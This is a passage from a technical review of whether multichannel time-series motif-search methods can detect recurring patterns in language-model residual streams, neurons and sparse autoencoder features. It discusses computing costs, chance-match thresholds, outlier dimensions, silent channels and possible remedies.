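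For each sensor, MINT builds a square table of the distances between that sensor's windows. It shrinks these tables, filters out noise, stacks them, and breaks the stack into a few components. Each component has a weight for every sensor and every stretch of time. Sensors with high weights in the same component share a pattern of repetition.

Kaka and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of real recordings with noise. They chose windows covering 10% of each recording. For a quarter of the sensors, they replaced all the data with noise. For another quarter, they replaced only the data outside the windows, and for the rest, only the data inside them. In all 50 trials on the traffic data, the six strongest intervals of at least one component all overlapped the chosen windows. Random selection would achieve this in at most 0.6% of trials.

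The result is encouraging for patterns shared by many sensors, but each planted group contained at least a quarter of the sensors. The test therefore provides little evidence about patterns shared by only ten channels among thousands.

Memory would also be a problem with all 8,303 sensors. For a year of readings every 15 minutes, MINT shrinks each sensor's table to about 1,107 by 1,107. Stacking the tables for all the sensors would take about 81 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, more than the 64 GiB available on the machine Kaka and colleagues used.

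| Method | Target | Most channels in a test | Data in that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Motif sets | 93 | Real recordings |
| MINT | Shared repetition | 108 | Metro stations |
| CHIME | Motifs of any length | 200 | Random walks, for timing |
| mSTAMP | Pair motifs | 260 | Planted motif and random walks |
| MOMENTI | Pair motifs | 288 | Real recording and random walks |
| Count sketch | Discords | 10,000 | Random walks |

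A residual stream with 4,096 coordinates has about 14 times as many channels as the widest motif search in the table. The count sketch has handled more channels than that, but it depends on the same property that makes sums unsuitable for finding matches.

### What a search of 4,096 channels would cost

In *Time Series Mining at Petascale Performance*, Raoofy, Karlstetter and colleagues (2020) ran the largest computation of a multichannel matrix profile, on 128 channels of a million steps each. They adapted mSTAMP for a supercomputer, and the main calculation took about 20 seconds on 262,144 processor cores. They used random numbers because the running time does not depend on the values in the data, so the result can be used to estimate the time for other data.

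Raoofy and colleagues fitted a formula to 283 runs of different sizes. On p cores, the main calculation takes about

5.644 × 10⁻⁹ × n² · d · log₂ d / p seconds.

For the million-step run, this gives 21 seconds, close to the measured time. The program spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so adding cores to a single machine eventually stops speeding it up. On a 48-core machine, it ran fastest with 36 cores.

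Graphics cards suit this work better because they read memory faster and do many simple calculations at once. According to *Paper titled "Exploiting Reduced Precision for GPU-based Time Series Mining" is accepted*, a notice from the Technical University of Munich, a version for one NVIDIA A100 card was 54 times faster than an optimised program on a single ordinary machine. Storing numbers with fewer digits made it another 1.4 times faster, and the results were still accurate enough in the case studies. The loss of accuracy may be greater for activations, because rescaling a nearly flat window divides by a very small number, which magnifies rounding errors.

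The table extrapolates the formula to 4,096 channels, 32 times as many as in the supercomputer run. The graphics card column also assumes that the 54-fold gain holds with this many channels and relative to this machine.

| Tokens | 36 cores | One graphics card | Profile and index for every k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.7 GB |
| 100,000 | 21 hours | 24 minutes | 6.6 GB |
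| 1,000,000 | 89 days | 40 hours | 66 GB |

The memory column counts eight bytes for each number in the final output. The program needs several times that much while it runs, because it also stores running products for every window in every channel and a second copy of the output. At 100,000 tokens, the total should still fit on one of the supercomputer's 96-gigabyte machines. At a million tokens, the program would have to split the work into blocks.

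Keeping only ten values of k reduces the output for 100,000 tokens from 6.6 gigabytes to 16 megabytes, but the running products alone would still take 3.3 gigabytes.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, processing one layer of neurons would take about four times as long as processing the residual stream. Processing the neurons of all 32 layers together would take about 176 times as long, or roughly 40 minutes on a graphics card for 10,000 tokens.

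These times assume well-optimised code, and the most accessible software is slower. STUMPY's documentation gives a single-channel example for graphics cards and a separate function for multichannel data. That function took 84 seconds on the 32-channel song with eight cores. If running time grows as n² d log d, searching 4,096 channels on the same machine would take about two weeks for 100,000 tokens and about three hours for 10,000.

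### Computing time or false matches?

For up to about 100,000 tokens, false matches limit the search more than computation does. Ordinary software can search 10,000 tokens in a reasonable time, but by the white-noise calculation, a ten-channel motif still needs an average correlation of 0.76 with 20-token windows. Faster hardware doesn't lower that threshold, and neither does MOMENTI, which looks for the same closest pair as mSTAMP and so returns the same false matches.

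More data doesn't make a pair motif easier to find either. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens makes the search take 100 times as much computation and raises the required correlation from 0.76 to 0.77. The extra tokens are useful mainly if the pattern occurs many times and the method searches for sets of occurrences, as LAMA does.

Searching fewer channels helps with both problems. If an analyst had a good reason to search only 100 of the 4,096 coordinates, and chose them without looking at the matches, the required correlation for a ten-channel motif would fall from 0.76 to about 0.60. The search would also run about 74 times faster.

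Computing time matters again when the analyst measures the level of chance matches directly, by repeating the search on scrambled data. A hundred repeats at 100,000 tokens would take about 40 hours on one graphics card, or 89 days on 36 cores. At 10,000 tokens, they would take about 24 minutes on the card, or 21 hours on the cores.

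## Can these methods find motifs in the residual stream?

Channel selection helps only if a motif is concentrated in a few channels. In a boxing recording, each channel is a joint, so a punch moves some channels but not others. The coordinates of a residual stream have no such predefined meaning. A recurring computation might appear in ten of them, or it might shift the vector along a direction that involves all 4,096 a little. mSTAMP and its relatives select subsets of coordinates, and in the second case no small subset contains the motif.

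### Why the coordinates could be arbitrary

Ferrando and colleagues explain the issue with a small linear network that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. Rotating the intermediate values with a matrix O and undoing the rotation just before W₂ changes the intermediate coordinates but not the output, since xW₁OO⁻¹W₂ = xW₁W₂. The original coordinates are therefore one of infinitely many choices that give the same output.

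A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately removes this freedom, because rotating before the function gives a different result from rotating after it. This is why neurons form a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function. Blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, and the normalisation step before each block mostly rescales the vector as a whole. That step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, but the next matrix can absorb it. Little in the architecture therefore favours features that line up with the coordinates.

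Superposition is another reason to expect spread-out directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as a layer of dimension n linearly representing many more than n features. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, at most 4,096 features can each have a coordinate to themselves, so any others must share. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that language models are strongly superposed. But superposition doesn't determine how many coordinates each feature uses. Features could each use ten coordinates and still overlap, and channel selection could in principle find such features.

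### A motif along one direction

Suppose a motif lies along a single direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, so each coordinate has a weight of ±1/64. The motif's amplitude along that direction is five times the noise in any one coordinate, and the noise is white and independent.

Along the direction, the pattern has 25 times the variance of the noise, so two occurrences correlate at 25/26, or 0.96. In a single coordinate, the pattern is only 5/64 as large as the noise, so its share of the variance and the correlation between occurrences are both about 0.006. Chance correlations between 20-step windows in one channel are typically about ±0.22, too large for the motif to be detected there. The ten best-matching coordinates would match by chance, as they would for any two unrelated windows.

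An all-channel search adds up the 4,096 small correlations. For an amplitude of A times the noise, the total is

A² / (1 + A²/d),

which is about 25 for A = 5. This falls well short of the 85 that the best chance pair reaches in 10,000 steps. At ten times the noise, the total is about 98 and the all-channel search just succeeds, roughly four times in five. Selecting a few coordinates still fails, because each one correlates at only 0.024.

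Spreading a motif across coordinates helps the all-channel search, because no channel can contribute more than 1 to the total, however strong the pattern is. If the same pattern with A = 5 occupied a single coordinate, it would add only 0.96.

Real directions may lie between these extremes. The table shows the correlation in each of ten coordinates when those ten split a given fraction of the direction's squared length equally. A ten-channel motif needs a correlation of about 0.76 with 20-step windows and 0.40 with 100-step windows.

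| Share held by the ten coordinates | Correlation, A = 5 | Correlation, A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% (typical of a random direction) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.91 |

With 20-step windows and A = 10, the ten coordinates would need to hold about a third of the squared length. With 100-step windows, 7% would be enough.

### How concentrated are real directions?

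In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether residual-stream coordinates are special. They ran 627 sentences through 12 language models and compared the models in pairs. For each coordinate of one model, they used some of the sentences to find the best-correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on the rest. They repeated the matching after rotating the coordinates at random. If the original coordinates were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference to the correlations.

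Randomly rotating the coordinates lowered the average correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, and the drop appeared in all 12 pairs. The original coordinates also matched human brain responses and linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness, slightly better than rotated ones did. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than either, so most of the shared structure is not aligned with the original coordinates.

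The same group trained linear readouts for linguistic features and found that, in every model, the readout weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates than after any random rotation. This is encouraging for channel selection, but the group averaged activations over all the tokens in each sentence. The result therefore concerns what a sentence is about or whether it is grammatical, and patterns that unfold from token to token might behave differently.

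Some individual directions look more concentrated in a few coordinates. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) examines the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A small number of coordinates hold a disproportionate share of its squared length. Steering the model with the largest coordinates worked, while steering with a similar number of the smallest ones failed. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports that a small set of coordinates, consistent across layers, controls which language a model writes in. As few as 50 sentences were enough to identify them.

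*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that different steering methods agree on a small subset of coordinates that matters most. It also found that steering refusal still mostly worked after up to about 40% of the steering vector's coordinates were deleted at random, and it takes this as a sign that the signal is spread redundantly. But a fairly concentrated signal would produce the same result, because deleting 40% at random would, on average, leave six of ten important coordinates in place.

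These examples are weaker evidence for motif search than they appear. Language usually stays the same throughout a document, so it shifts a channel's level without giving it a shape, and z-normalisation removes that shift. The refusal direction uses raw activation values, so a coordinate with a large scale can differ greatly between prompts without being very informative. Motif search depends instead on how large a pattern is compared with the other variation in the same coordinate.

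Both theory and training experiments support the view that the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) predicts that trained transformers have privileged axes inside the feed-forward and attention blocks but not in the residual stream. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. Two that differed only in their random seed represented the same concepts along sets of directions about 90° apart, no closer than unrelated directions would be. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations partway through the network before training, and the models reached the same quality across 25 runs with 13 different rotations.

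Oskin's results show that training does not require any particular set of axes, but they don't show that concepts are spread across many coordinates within a given model. If two models stored the same concept in different sets of ten coordinates, their directions for it would also be about 90° apart. A motif search requires only that each motif use few coordinates, and these can differ between models.

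Training may create the slight preference for the original coordinates, even though the architecture does not. De Varda and colleagues measured five model sizes and found that the advantage of the original coordinates averaged 0.003 before training, which was not significant, and 0.014 at the end. They suggest that the advantage comes partly from Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes because it scales each weight's update separately.

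### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

A few coordinates are clearly special, but for reasons that make motif search harder. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that two of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base, an early language model, have unusually large normalisation weights in most layers. Disabling both roughly doubled the model's prediction loss, while disabling two random coordinates barely changed it. Researchers call such coordinates outlier dimensions.

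Newer models also have outlier coordinates. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) looked for coordinates with unusually large attention weights in at least three layers. They found 52, 54 and 164 in three LLaMA models with 4,096 coordinates each. One coordinate of LLaMA-2 had unusually large attention output weights in all 32 layers.

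Massive activations are a more extreme case, in which a coordinate takes an enormous value at a few tokens. A common definition requires a value above 100 that is also at least 1,000 times the median for that token. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports such values in 20 of 24 recent open models. The largest activation ranged from the hundreds in some models to nearly 700,000 in Gemma 3 27B.

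In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) found that massive activations occur mainly in one to three coordinates, depending on the training run. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinate in common. Within one trained model, though, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated texts.

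What these coordinates track has little to do with the meaning of a passage:

- **Position.** Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text. In seven models, more than 98% of the items triggered massive activations there, but they rarely did so at later positions.
- **Delimiters.** Full stops and line breaks can trigger them by a similar route, because in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves.
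- **Token frequency.** Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found that values in BERT's outlier dimensions correlate with how common a token was in the training data. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites 2025 work in which last-layer outlier dimensions push the model towards predicting frequent tokens.

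Z-normalisation removes the size of a spike but keeps its shape. In a 20-step window with one spike and otherwise negligible values, the spike becomes 4.36 and every other value becomes −0.23, whether the spike was 1,000 or 600,000. If two windows have spikes at the same position, each 1,000 times the ordinary variation in its channel, the distance between the windows is only about 0.03. The best chance match in any one of 4,096 channels has a correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to a distance of more than 1.2.

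The coordinates also spike together, and Sun and colleagues found that they keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that these tokens have highly consistent properties across inputs and layers. If a model has three such coordinates, a search for motifs in one, two or three channels would return two tokens with spikes.

Larger values of k reduce the problem but don't remove it. In a sequence of 10,000 tokens made up of twenty documents, each starting with a spike in the same three coordinates, 190 pairs of windows already match in three channels and need only seven more chance matches to reach ten. A true ten-channel motif would need a correlation of about 0.87 to beat the best of these pairs, compared with 0.76 without the spikes. Spikes at delimiters would raise this threshold slightly.

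Outlier dimensions that track token frequency could produce subtler false motifs. Two passages with common and rare words in the same order might match in those dimensions even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The simplest remedy is to delete the affected channels before the search. The same channels are affected across texts, so an analyst only has to identify them once for each model, and deleting three of 4,096 channels discards almost no data. Dropping the first token of each document also helps. Dropping every full stop would be impractical because most 20-token windows contain one and would also have to be dropped.

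The choice of layer also matters. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in Llama 2 7B appear at the fourth of 64 blocks and disappear at the 62nd. Some models may not have them. McClendon and colleagues cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another group trained without the usual outliers by replacing the Adam optimizer.

### Changing the basis before the search

If a motif lies along one direction, the analyst can create a channel whose value at each token is the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. In the worked example, this raises the correlation between occurrences from 0.006 to 0.96.

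The table gives the amplitude a spread-out motif needs to match the best chance pair in 10,000 steps of white noise.

| Channels searched | Amplitude needed, m = 20 | Amplitude needed, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 original coordinates added together | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| 4,096 new channels, one of them the motif's direction | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 new channels, one of them the motif's direction | 4.1 | 1.2 |
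| The motif's direction alone | 3.2 | 1.1 |

Even in the right basis, a motif with an amplitude of five would only match about as well as the best of 4,096 channels in 20-step windows. In 100-step windows it would match much better than any of them, but a search in the original coordinates would still miss it. The hard part is finding the right direction without already knowing the motif.

### Principal components

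Principal component analysis is the standard way to choose new axes from the data. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that pairs of components can separate meaningful factors in trained embeddings. *From Stories to Features* (2026) also reports that concept vectors vary more across tokens than random directions do, which should make principal components more likely to capture them.

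But a rare motif adds little variance. In the worked example, two 20-step occurrences cover 40 of the 10,000 steps, so they raise the variance along the motif's direction by only a tenth of the noise variance. According to random matrix theory, with 4,096 channels and 10,000 steps, a direction needs about 64% extra variance before any principal component begins to line up with it. The motif would have to occur about 13 times to reach that threshold, or four times if its amplitude were ten. Principal components are therefore least useful for pair motifs, the kind mSTAMP looks for.

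Real activations are far from white noise, and their highest-variance directions often reflect something other than the model's main computation. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after the third block. Keeping only the top 64 directions in blocks 3 to 8 preserved about 99% of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 524. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions of highest variance and the 128 most useful for predicting the final block's output overlapped by 4%, compared with about 3% for two random sets of that size.

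*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) tested how different directions affect GPT-2's predictions by adding small changes of equal size to its final activations. Changes along the eight directions of highest variance shifted the predictions about a fifth as much as changes along random directions. Across six models, keeping predictions close to normal required 70% to 90% of the residual stream's dimensions. One or two directions dominated the variance in GPT-2's final layer, and one did in a middle layer of the Qwen models, but Pythia-70m had no dominant direction.

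Directions linked to specific information also differ in how much variance they account for. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the direction that best separates true from false statements in nine tasks. That direction accounted for 29% of the variance in one task but about 1% or less in five others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found that in 18 models, the direction of the token a model is about to predict is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variance.

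An analyst who keeps only the top components could easily discard the motif. Keeping all 4,096 components avoids this, and z-normalisation then gives low-variance components as much weight as high-variance ones. The motif may still be spread over many components, and then the new basis is no better than the original.

Massive activations should be removed before any change of basis. Chen and colleagues note that some compression methods rotate activations to remove outlier channels, but this would make motif search harder. A spike of 10,000 in one channel, spread evenly over 4,096 channels, would become a spike of about 156 in every channel, and deleting three channels would no longer remove it.

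### Learned directions

An analyst can project the activations onto directions that researchers have already linked to a concept or behavior, such as truth, refusal or the prediction of a particular token, instead of choosing directions by variance. A few hundred such directions would give far fewer channels than the residual stream has, and each channel would have a tentative interpretation. The search could then find repeated combinations, such as one channel rising while another falls over the same 30 tokens. It would miss any motif that involves only directions nobody has looked for.

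Nearly parallel directions would act as duplicate channels. The directions also have to come from the layer being searched. Oskin found that the set of concept directions rotates from one layer to the next, so a direction learned in layer 5 may represent something else in layer 9.

Work by De Varda and colleagues suggests that a single change of basis could serve many features at once. They found one rotation that matched all 16 of their linguistic tasks as well as a separate rotation for each task did. However, those tasks have only 23 targets (one for each yes-or-no task and one for each scale on which people rated words), which fit easily into a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the group had labels for all of them. A general search would need thousands of directions learned without labels, which sparse autoencoders are designed to learn.

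## Can these methods find motifs in neurons or sparse features?

The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so training can give individual neurons distinct roles. This makes neurons better candidates for a motif search than residual-stream coordinates.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with coordinates of the block's output, the numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. They looked for the smallest set of units the model needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They scored each unit by its estimated effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb, kept the highest-scoring units, and replaced the rest with their average values. The set was about a hundred times smaller with neurons than with output coordinates.

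### How few neurons carry a behaviour?

Using a more accurate scoring method, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, roughly as few as with the sparse features they tested. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because they count a neuron at two token positions as two units. In a second test, they asked 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

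In both tests, the researchers first chose a behaviour to study. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that recur across ten million varied prompts. For each prompt, they picked the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then split the resulting network of links into groups.

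They then tested each group on new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while removing almost all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction nearly intact. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The six layers involved have 86,016 neurons, but keeping just these six and four others that are active on most kinds of text usually preserved the prediction.

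Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Groups of up to 16 neurons did so on 6.7%. Most prompts remain unexplained, either because their computations involve many neurons or because the method missed the right groups.

These numbers are encouraging for channel selection, but the neurons in a group are often in different layers. The "an" group has one neuron in each of six layers, so a search of one layer includes at most one of them. The white-noise formula, with 10,000 tokens and 20-token windows, gives a required correlation of about 0.97 for a motif in one of 14,336 channels. A search of all 32 layers has 458,752 channels but includes all six neurons, which lowers the required correlation to about 0.88. Including all six neurons helps more than the extra irrelevant channels hurt, although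 the search takes far longer.

Other groups of neurons lie within a single layer. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work that found 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform addition, both in plain arithmetic and in questions about months and weekdays. A 28-channel motif in that layer would need a correlation of about 0.74.

None of these experiments measured how similar a neuron's activations are from one occurrence to the next. Removing a neuron shows whether the prediction depends on it, and the neurons outside a group may be just as active as those inside it. The "an" group is also highly redundant. Removing any one of its six neurons made almost no difference, so the behaviour could survive even if some of them responded differently each time.

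### Neurons with several roles

Many neurons respond to more than one thing. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which compares neurons with learned features, warns that a single unit can respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns. The unrelated responses act as noise in a motif search. If a neuron takes part in a recurring computation but also reacts to some other word in one of the two windows, the correlation between its activations in those windows falls.

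The extent of the problem is disputed. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal that much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that generalise across related patterns. They also note that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms, and their method cannot represent this within a single division of the network.

Sparse features should have fewer unrelated responses than neurons, but training can split one concept among several features, so two occurrences of the same pattern may appear in different channels. Autoencoders also reconstruct their input imperfectly, and a search of the features cannot find a motif in the part they miss. The standard autoencoders that Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained for *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* left about 6% of the variance unexplained in a small Pythia model and 27% in Gemma 2 2B.

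### Silent channels

Each of those autoencoders has 16,384 features, of which about 20 are active on an average token. An average 20-token window therefore contains about 400 activations, so at least about 98% of the features are zero throughout the window.

Z-normalised distance is undefined for these flat windows because their standard deviation is zero. STUMPY divides by 1 instead, which turns a flat window into a row of zeros. Its source code sets the squared distance between two flat windows to 0. If only one window is flat, the squared distance is m, the window length, because the squared values of the other window always sum to m after z-normalisation.

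A squared distance of m corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. In white noise with 20-token windows, only about one unrelated pair in 80 has a correlation that high, so a flat window looks moderately similar to every active one. The table gives the distances for a feature that is either silent or active on a single token.

| First window | Second window | Distance, m = 20 | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
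| Silent | Silent | 0 | 1 |
| Silent | Active on token 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Active on token 5 | Active on token 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Active on token 5 | Active on token 6 | 6.5 | −0.05 |

The last row has the largest distance, even though an analyst would probably consider its two windows more alike than the two in the second row.

Suppose a recording has ten active channels and 4,000 silent ones, and a motif occurs in all ten active channels with r = 0.9. Each active channel has a distance of 2.0 for the motif pair and about 6.3 for an unrelated pair. The silent channels all have distances of zero, so they come first when mSTAMP sorts the distances.

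| Pair of windows | Average for k = 10 | k = 4,000 | k = 4,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motif | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Two passages with every channel silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the correct setting, k = 10, all three pairs have a perfect score and the ten chosen channels are all silent. Using all 4,010 channels separates the motif from unrelated text, but a pair of completely silent passages still scores better than the motif.

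In a real table of sparse features, any two 20-token windows share at least about 15,500 silent channels, so the k-channel matrix profile is zero everywhere for every k up to that number. STUMPY breaks ties by taking the earliest window, so it would report the first window in the file and an overlapping window that starts six tokens later, just outside the default exclusion zone.

A milder form of this problem affected the LAMA benchmark. When Schäfer and Leser added random noise to the recordings, nearly every method became less accurate, but mSTAMP's accuracy changed least because it had already been returning quiet stretches unrelated to the motif. The description-length rule would not help, since it also favours nearly constant channels.

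Neurons in Llama models behave differently because they are almost never exactly zero. Their nonlinear function, SiLU, gives a small but nonzero output for strongly negative inputs. STUMPY by default treats a window as constant only if all its values are identical, so its special rule for constant windows would rarely apply. Instead, rescaling enlarges an inactive neuron's tiny variations until they count as much as an active neuron's. Inactive neurons then act like ordinary irrelevant channels, which is less harmful than thousands of perfect matches.

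### Spikes

An active neuron or feature can cause the opposite error. As with massive activations, two windows with one spike each match perfectly if the spikes are at the same position, whatever their sizes. Windows start at every token, so any two activations of the same feature are at the same position in some pair of windows. A feature that is active on only two tokens in a text therefore produces a perfect one-channel motif if those tokens are far enough apart.

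Background noise weakens this effect only slightly. With 20-token windows, two aligned spikes give a correlation of about 0.83 when they are ten times as large as the neuron's ordinary variation, and 0.95 when they are twenty times as large.

With thousands of channels, many spikes line up by chance. Suppose that in any given window, one neuron in ten has a single dominant spike at a random position. Of the 14,336 neurons in one layer, about 143 would have a spike in both windows of an unrelated pair, and about seven of those would line up. Among the 50 million pairs of windows in 10,000 tokens, the highest number of spikes lined up by chance would be about 26. A real ten-neuron motif would not stand out, even if its occurrences matched perfectly.

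### Possible remedies

With the setting `normalize=False`, STUMPY computes unnormalised distances, comparing windows without rescaling them. Two aligned spikes of sizes 1 and 100 are then 99 apart, and an inactive neuron's small variations stay small. But two silent windows still have distance zero, and two nearly silent windows now have a distance close to zero, which makes the problem of inactive neurons worse.

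Schäfer and Leser ran LAMA with four distance measures on their 14 recordings. Z-normalised distance was the most accurate overall, and plain Euclidean distance was the least accurate. They found that plain Euclidean distance was very sensitive to stretches with little variation, such as the resting phases between physiotherapy exercises. It did better on one recording, "Ice Ice Baby".

**Correcting for noise.** If two windows contain the same pattern plus independent noise, the noise adds an expected amount to the squared distance. A corrected distance subtracts it:

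D² − 2m × (noise variance / window variance).

For a pattern with r = 0.9 and 20-token windows, the noise is a tenth of the variance and adds 4 to the squared distance. Subtracting 4 leaves about zero, as it should for a true match. But when two windows contain only noise, the expected squared distance is 40 and the correction subtracts all of it, so the windows look like a perfect match. This can be useful for anomaly detection, where two idle periods of a noisy sensor should count as normal. In a motif search, it would reintroduce the silent-channel problem for neurons.

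**Requiring activity.** A better rule is to compare a channel only if it varies enough in both windows. STUMPY provides most of what this requires through a documented option to supply a function that decides which windows count as constant. Used alone, this option would make inactive channels match perfectly, because STUMPY gives two constant windows a distance of zero. The analyst would also have to change the source code to make the distance infinite whenever either window is constant, so that silent channels come last in the sort.

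In the example with 4,010 channels, this rule leaves only the ten active ones, and the motif ranks first at k = 10 with an average distance of 2.0. However, the rule misses patterns in which a usually active channel goes quiet, its threshold may exclude weak but genuine activity, and it doesn't address spikes.

Removing channels that are never active in the recording is safe and makes the search faster. Removing rarely active channels discards the most specific features and still leaves many flat windows. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens is silent in 82% of 20-token windows. With 1,000 such features, about 670 would be silent in both windows of a typical pair.

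To match firing patterns, the analyst can replace each value with a 1 if the channel is active and a 0 if it is not, then count how many activations two windows share at the same positions. Positions where both windows are inactive add nothing to this count, and all activations count equally, regardless of size. Because the count is a sum over channels, sorting the channels by their individual counts still finds the best k for each pair of windows.

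The overlap expected by chance is also easy to estimate. With 20 of 16,384 features active on each token, two unrelated 20-token windows share about 0.5 activations on average. If all features were equally common and independent, the best of 50 million unrelated pairs would share about eight. A repeated pattern of ten features would just exceed that if each were active on one token, and would easily exceed it if each were active on three. But real features are not equally common, and if a tenth of them accounted for all the activity, the best unrelated pair would share about 21.

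Weighting rare activations more heavily would reduce this problem. A feature that is active on 20% of tokens is 40,000 times as likely to match by chance at a given position as one that is active on 0.1%. Shilov and colleagues made a similar correction when they linked neurons, because neurons that are often important often appear together even if they are unrelated. They also set aside 17 neurons that were among the most important on more than a fifth of prompts.

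Using firing patterns would also greatly reduce the computation needed for the search. If all features were equally common, 10,000 tokens would contain only about 1.2 million pairs of activations of the same feature. A program could list these pairs directly instead of measuring 16,384 distances for each of 50 million pairs of windows.

The main loss is the size of each activation and any gradual rise or fall. Matches still depend on exact alignment unless the program allows small shifts. For neurons, the analyst has to choose a threshold for activity and should keep the sign, because a Llama neuron can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

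| Method | Two silent windows | Aligned spikes of 1 and 100 | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-normalised distance | Perfect match | Perfect match | Level and amplitude |
| Unnormalised distance | Perfect match | 99 apart | Repeats at different strengths |
| Noise-corrected distance | Perfect match | Perfect match | The difference between a match and two stretches of noise |
| Requiring activity | Not compared | Perfect match | Patterns that include silence |
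| Deleting silent channels | Perfect match in the channels left | Perfect match | Rare features |
| Firing patterns | No points | One shared activation | Size and gradual shape |

For sparse features, firing patterns seem the most promising option, since the features are already close to on or off. For neurons, requiring activity would keep more information, but the analyst would also have to limit the effect of spikes, for example by capping extreme values. Nobody appears to have tested either approach in a motif search on language model activations.

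### Do features vary over several tokens?

A motif must have structure that spans a whole window, but the standard autoencoder processes each token separately. This assumes that activations are independent over time, and Lubana and colleagues argue that activations do not fit this assumption.

Luo and colleagues measured how long a feature's signal lasts by tracking how strongly the residual stream still pointed in the feature's direction on tokens after the feature was active. The signal faded gradually, at very different rates for different features. It faded faster in a control text made of sentences from different documents, so some of the persistence depends on the document as a whole.

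They then trained an autoencoder in which each feature has a persistent state. At every token, the new state is

λ × (previous state) + (1 − λ) × (current activation),

where the autoencoder learns a separate λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. Without new activations, the state halves in about 7 tokens if λ is 0.9, 69 tokens if it is 0.99, and 693 tokens at the maximum.

Most features were fast, with a small tail of slow ones. Fast features often respond to letters, parts of words or grammatical patterns, and are active on nouns more often than expected. Slow features are more active on punctuation and conjunctions and tend to follow the broad subject of a passage. The slowest features alone predicted the subject almost as well as features chosen using subject labels.

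Neither very fast nor very slow features suit a search with 20-token windows. A fast feature usually appears as one or two spikes. About 20 features are active on each token, so two occurrences of the same word could match in up to 20 channels, and the motif would show only that the word was repeated. A slow feature mostly shifts the level of a whole window, which z-normalisation removes. The most useful features would rise and fall over roughly 5 to 20 tokens, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.87 and 0.97. The learned λ values cover a broad range, so some features should behave this way.

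Searching the persistent states would create a new kind of false match. When a feature receives no new activation, its state follows the same decay curve every time, only at a different height. Z-normalisation removes the height, so any two such windows match perfectly. The analyst should search the underlying activations instead.

These methods also cannot find firing patterns shorter than three steps. STUMPY rejects such short windows because every two-step window that rises becomes −1, 1 after rescaling, whatever its values. Yet common phrases such as "each other" are the largest class of neuron groups that Shilov and colleagues found, making up 42% of the groups they classified.

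Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt, so their groups show which neurons act together at that position. They expect their method to miss computations that extend over several tokens. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons might process the two numbers as they appear and others might add them at the equals sign. A motif search over windows of tokens could in principle find such a sequence if the same neurons acted in the same order each time.

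## How can a motif found in activations be tested?

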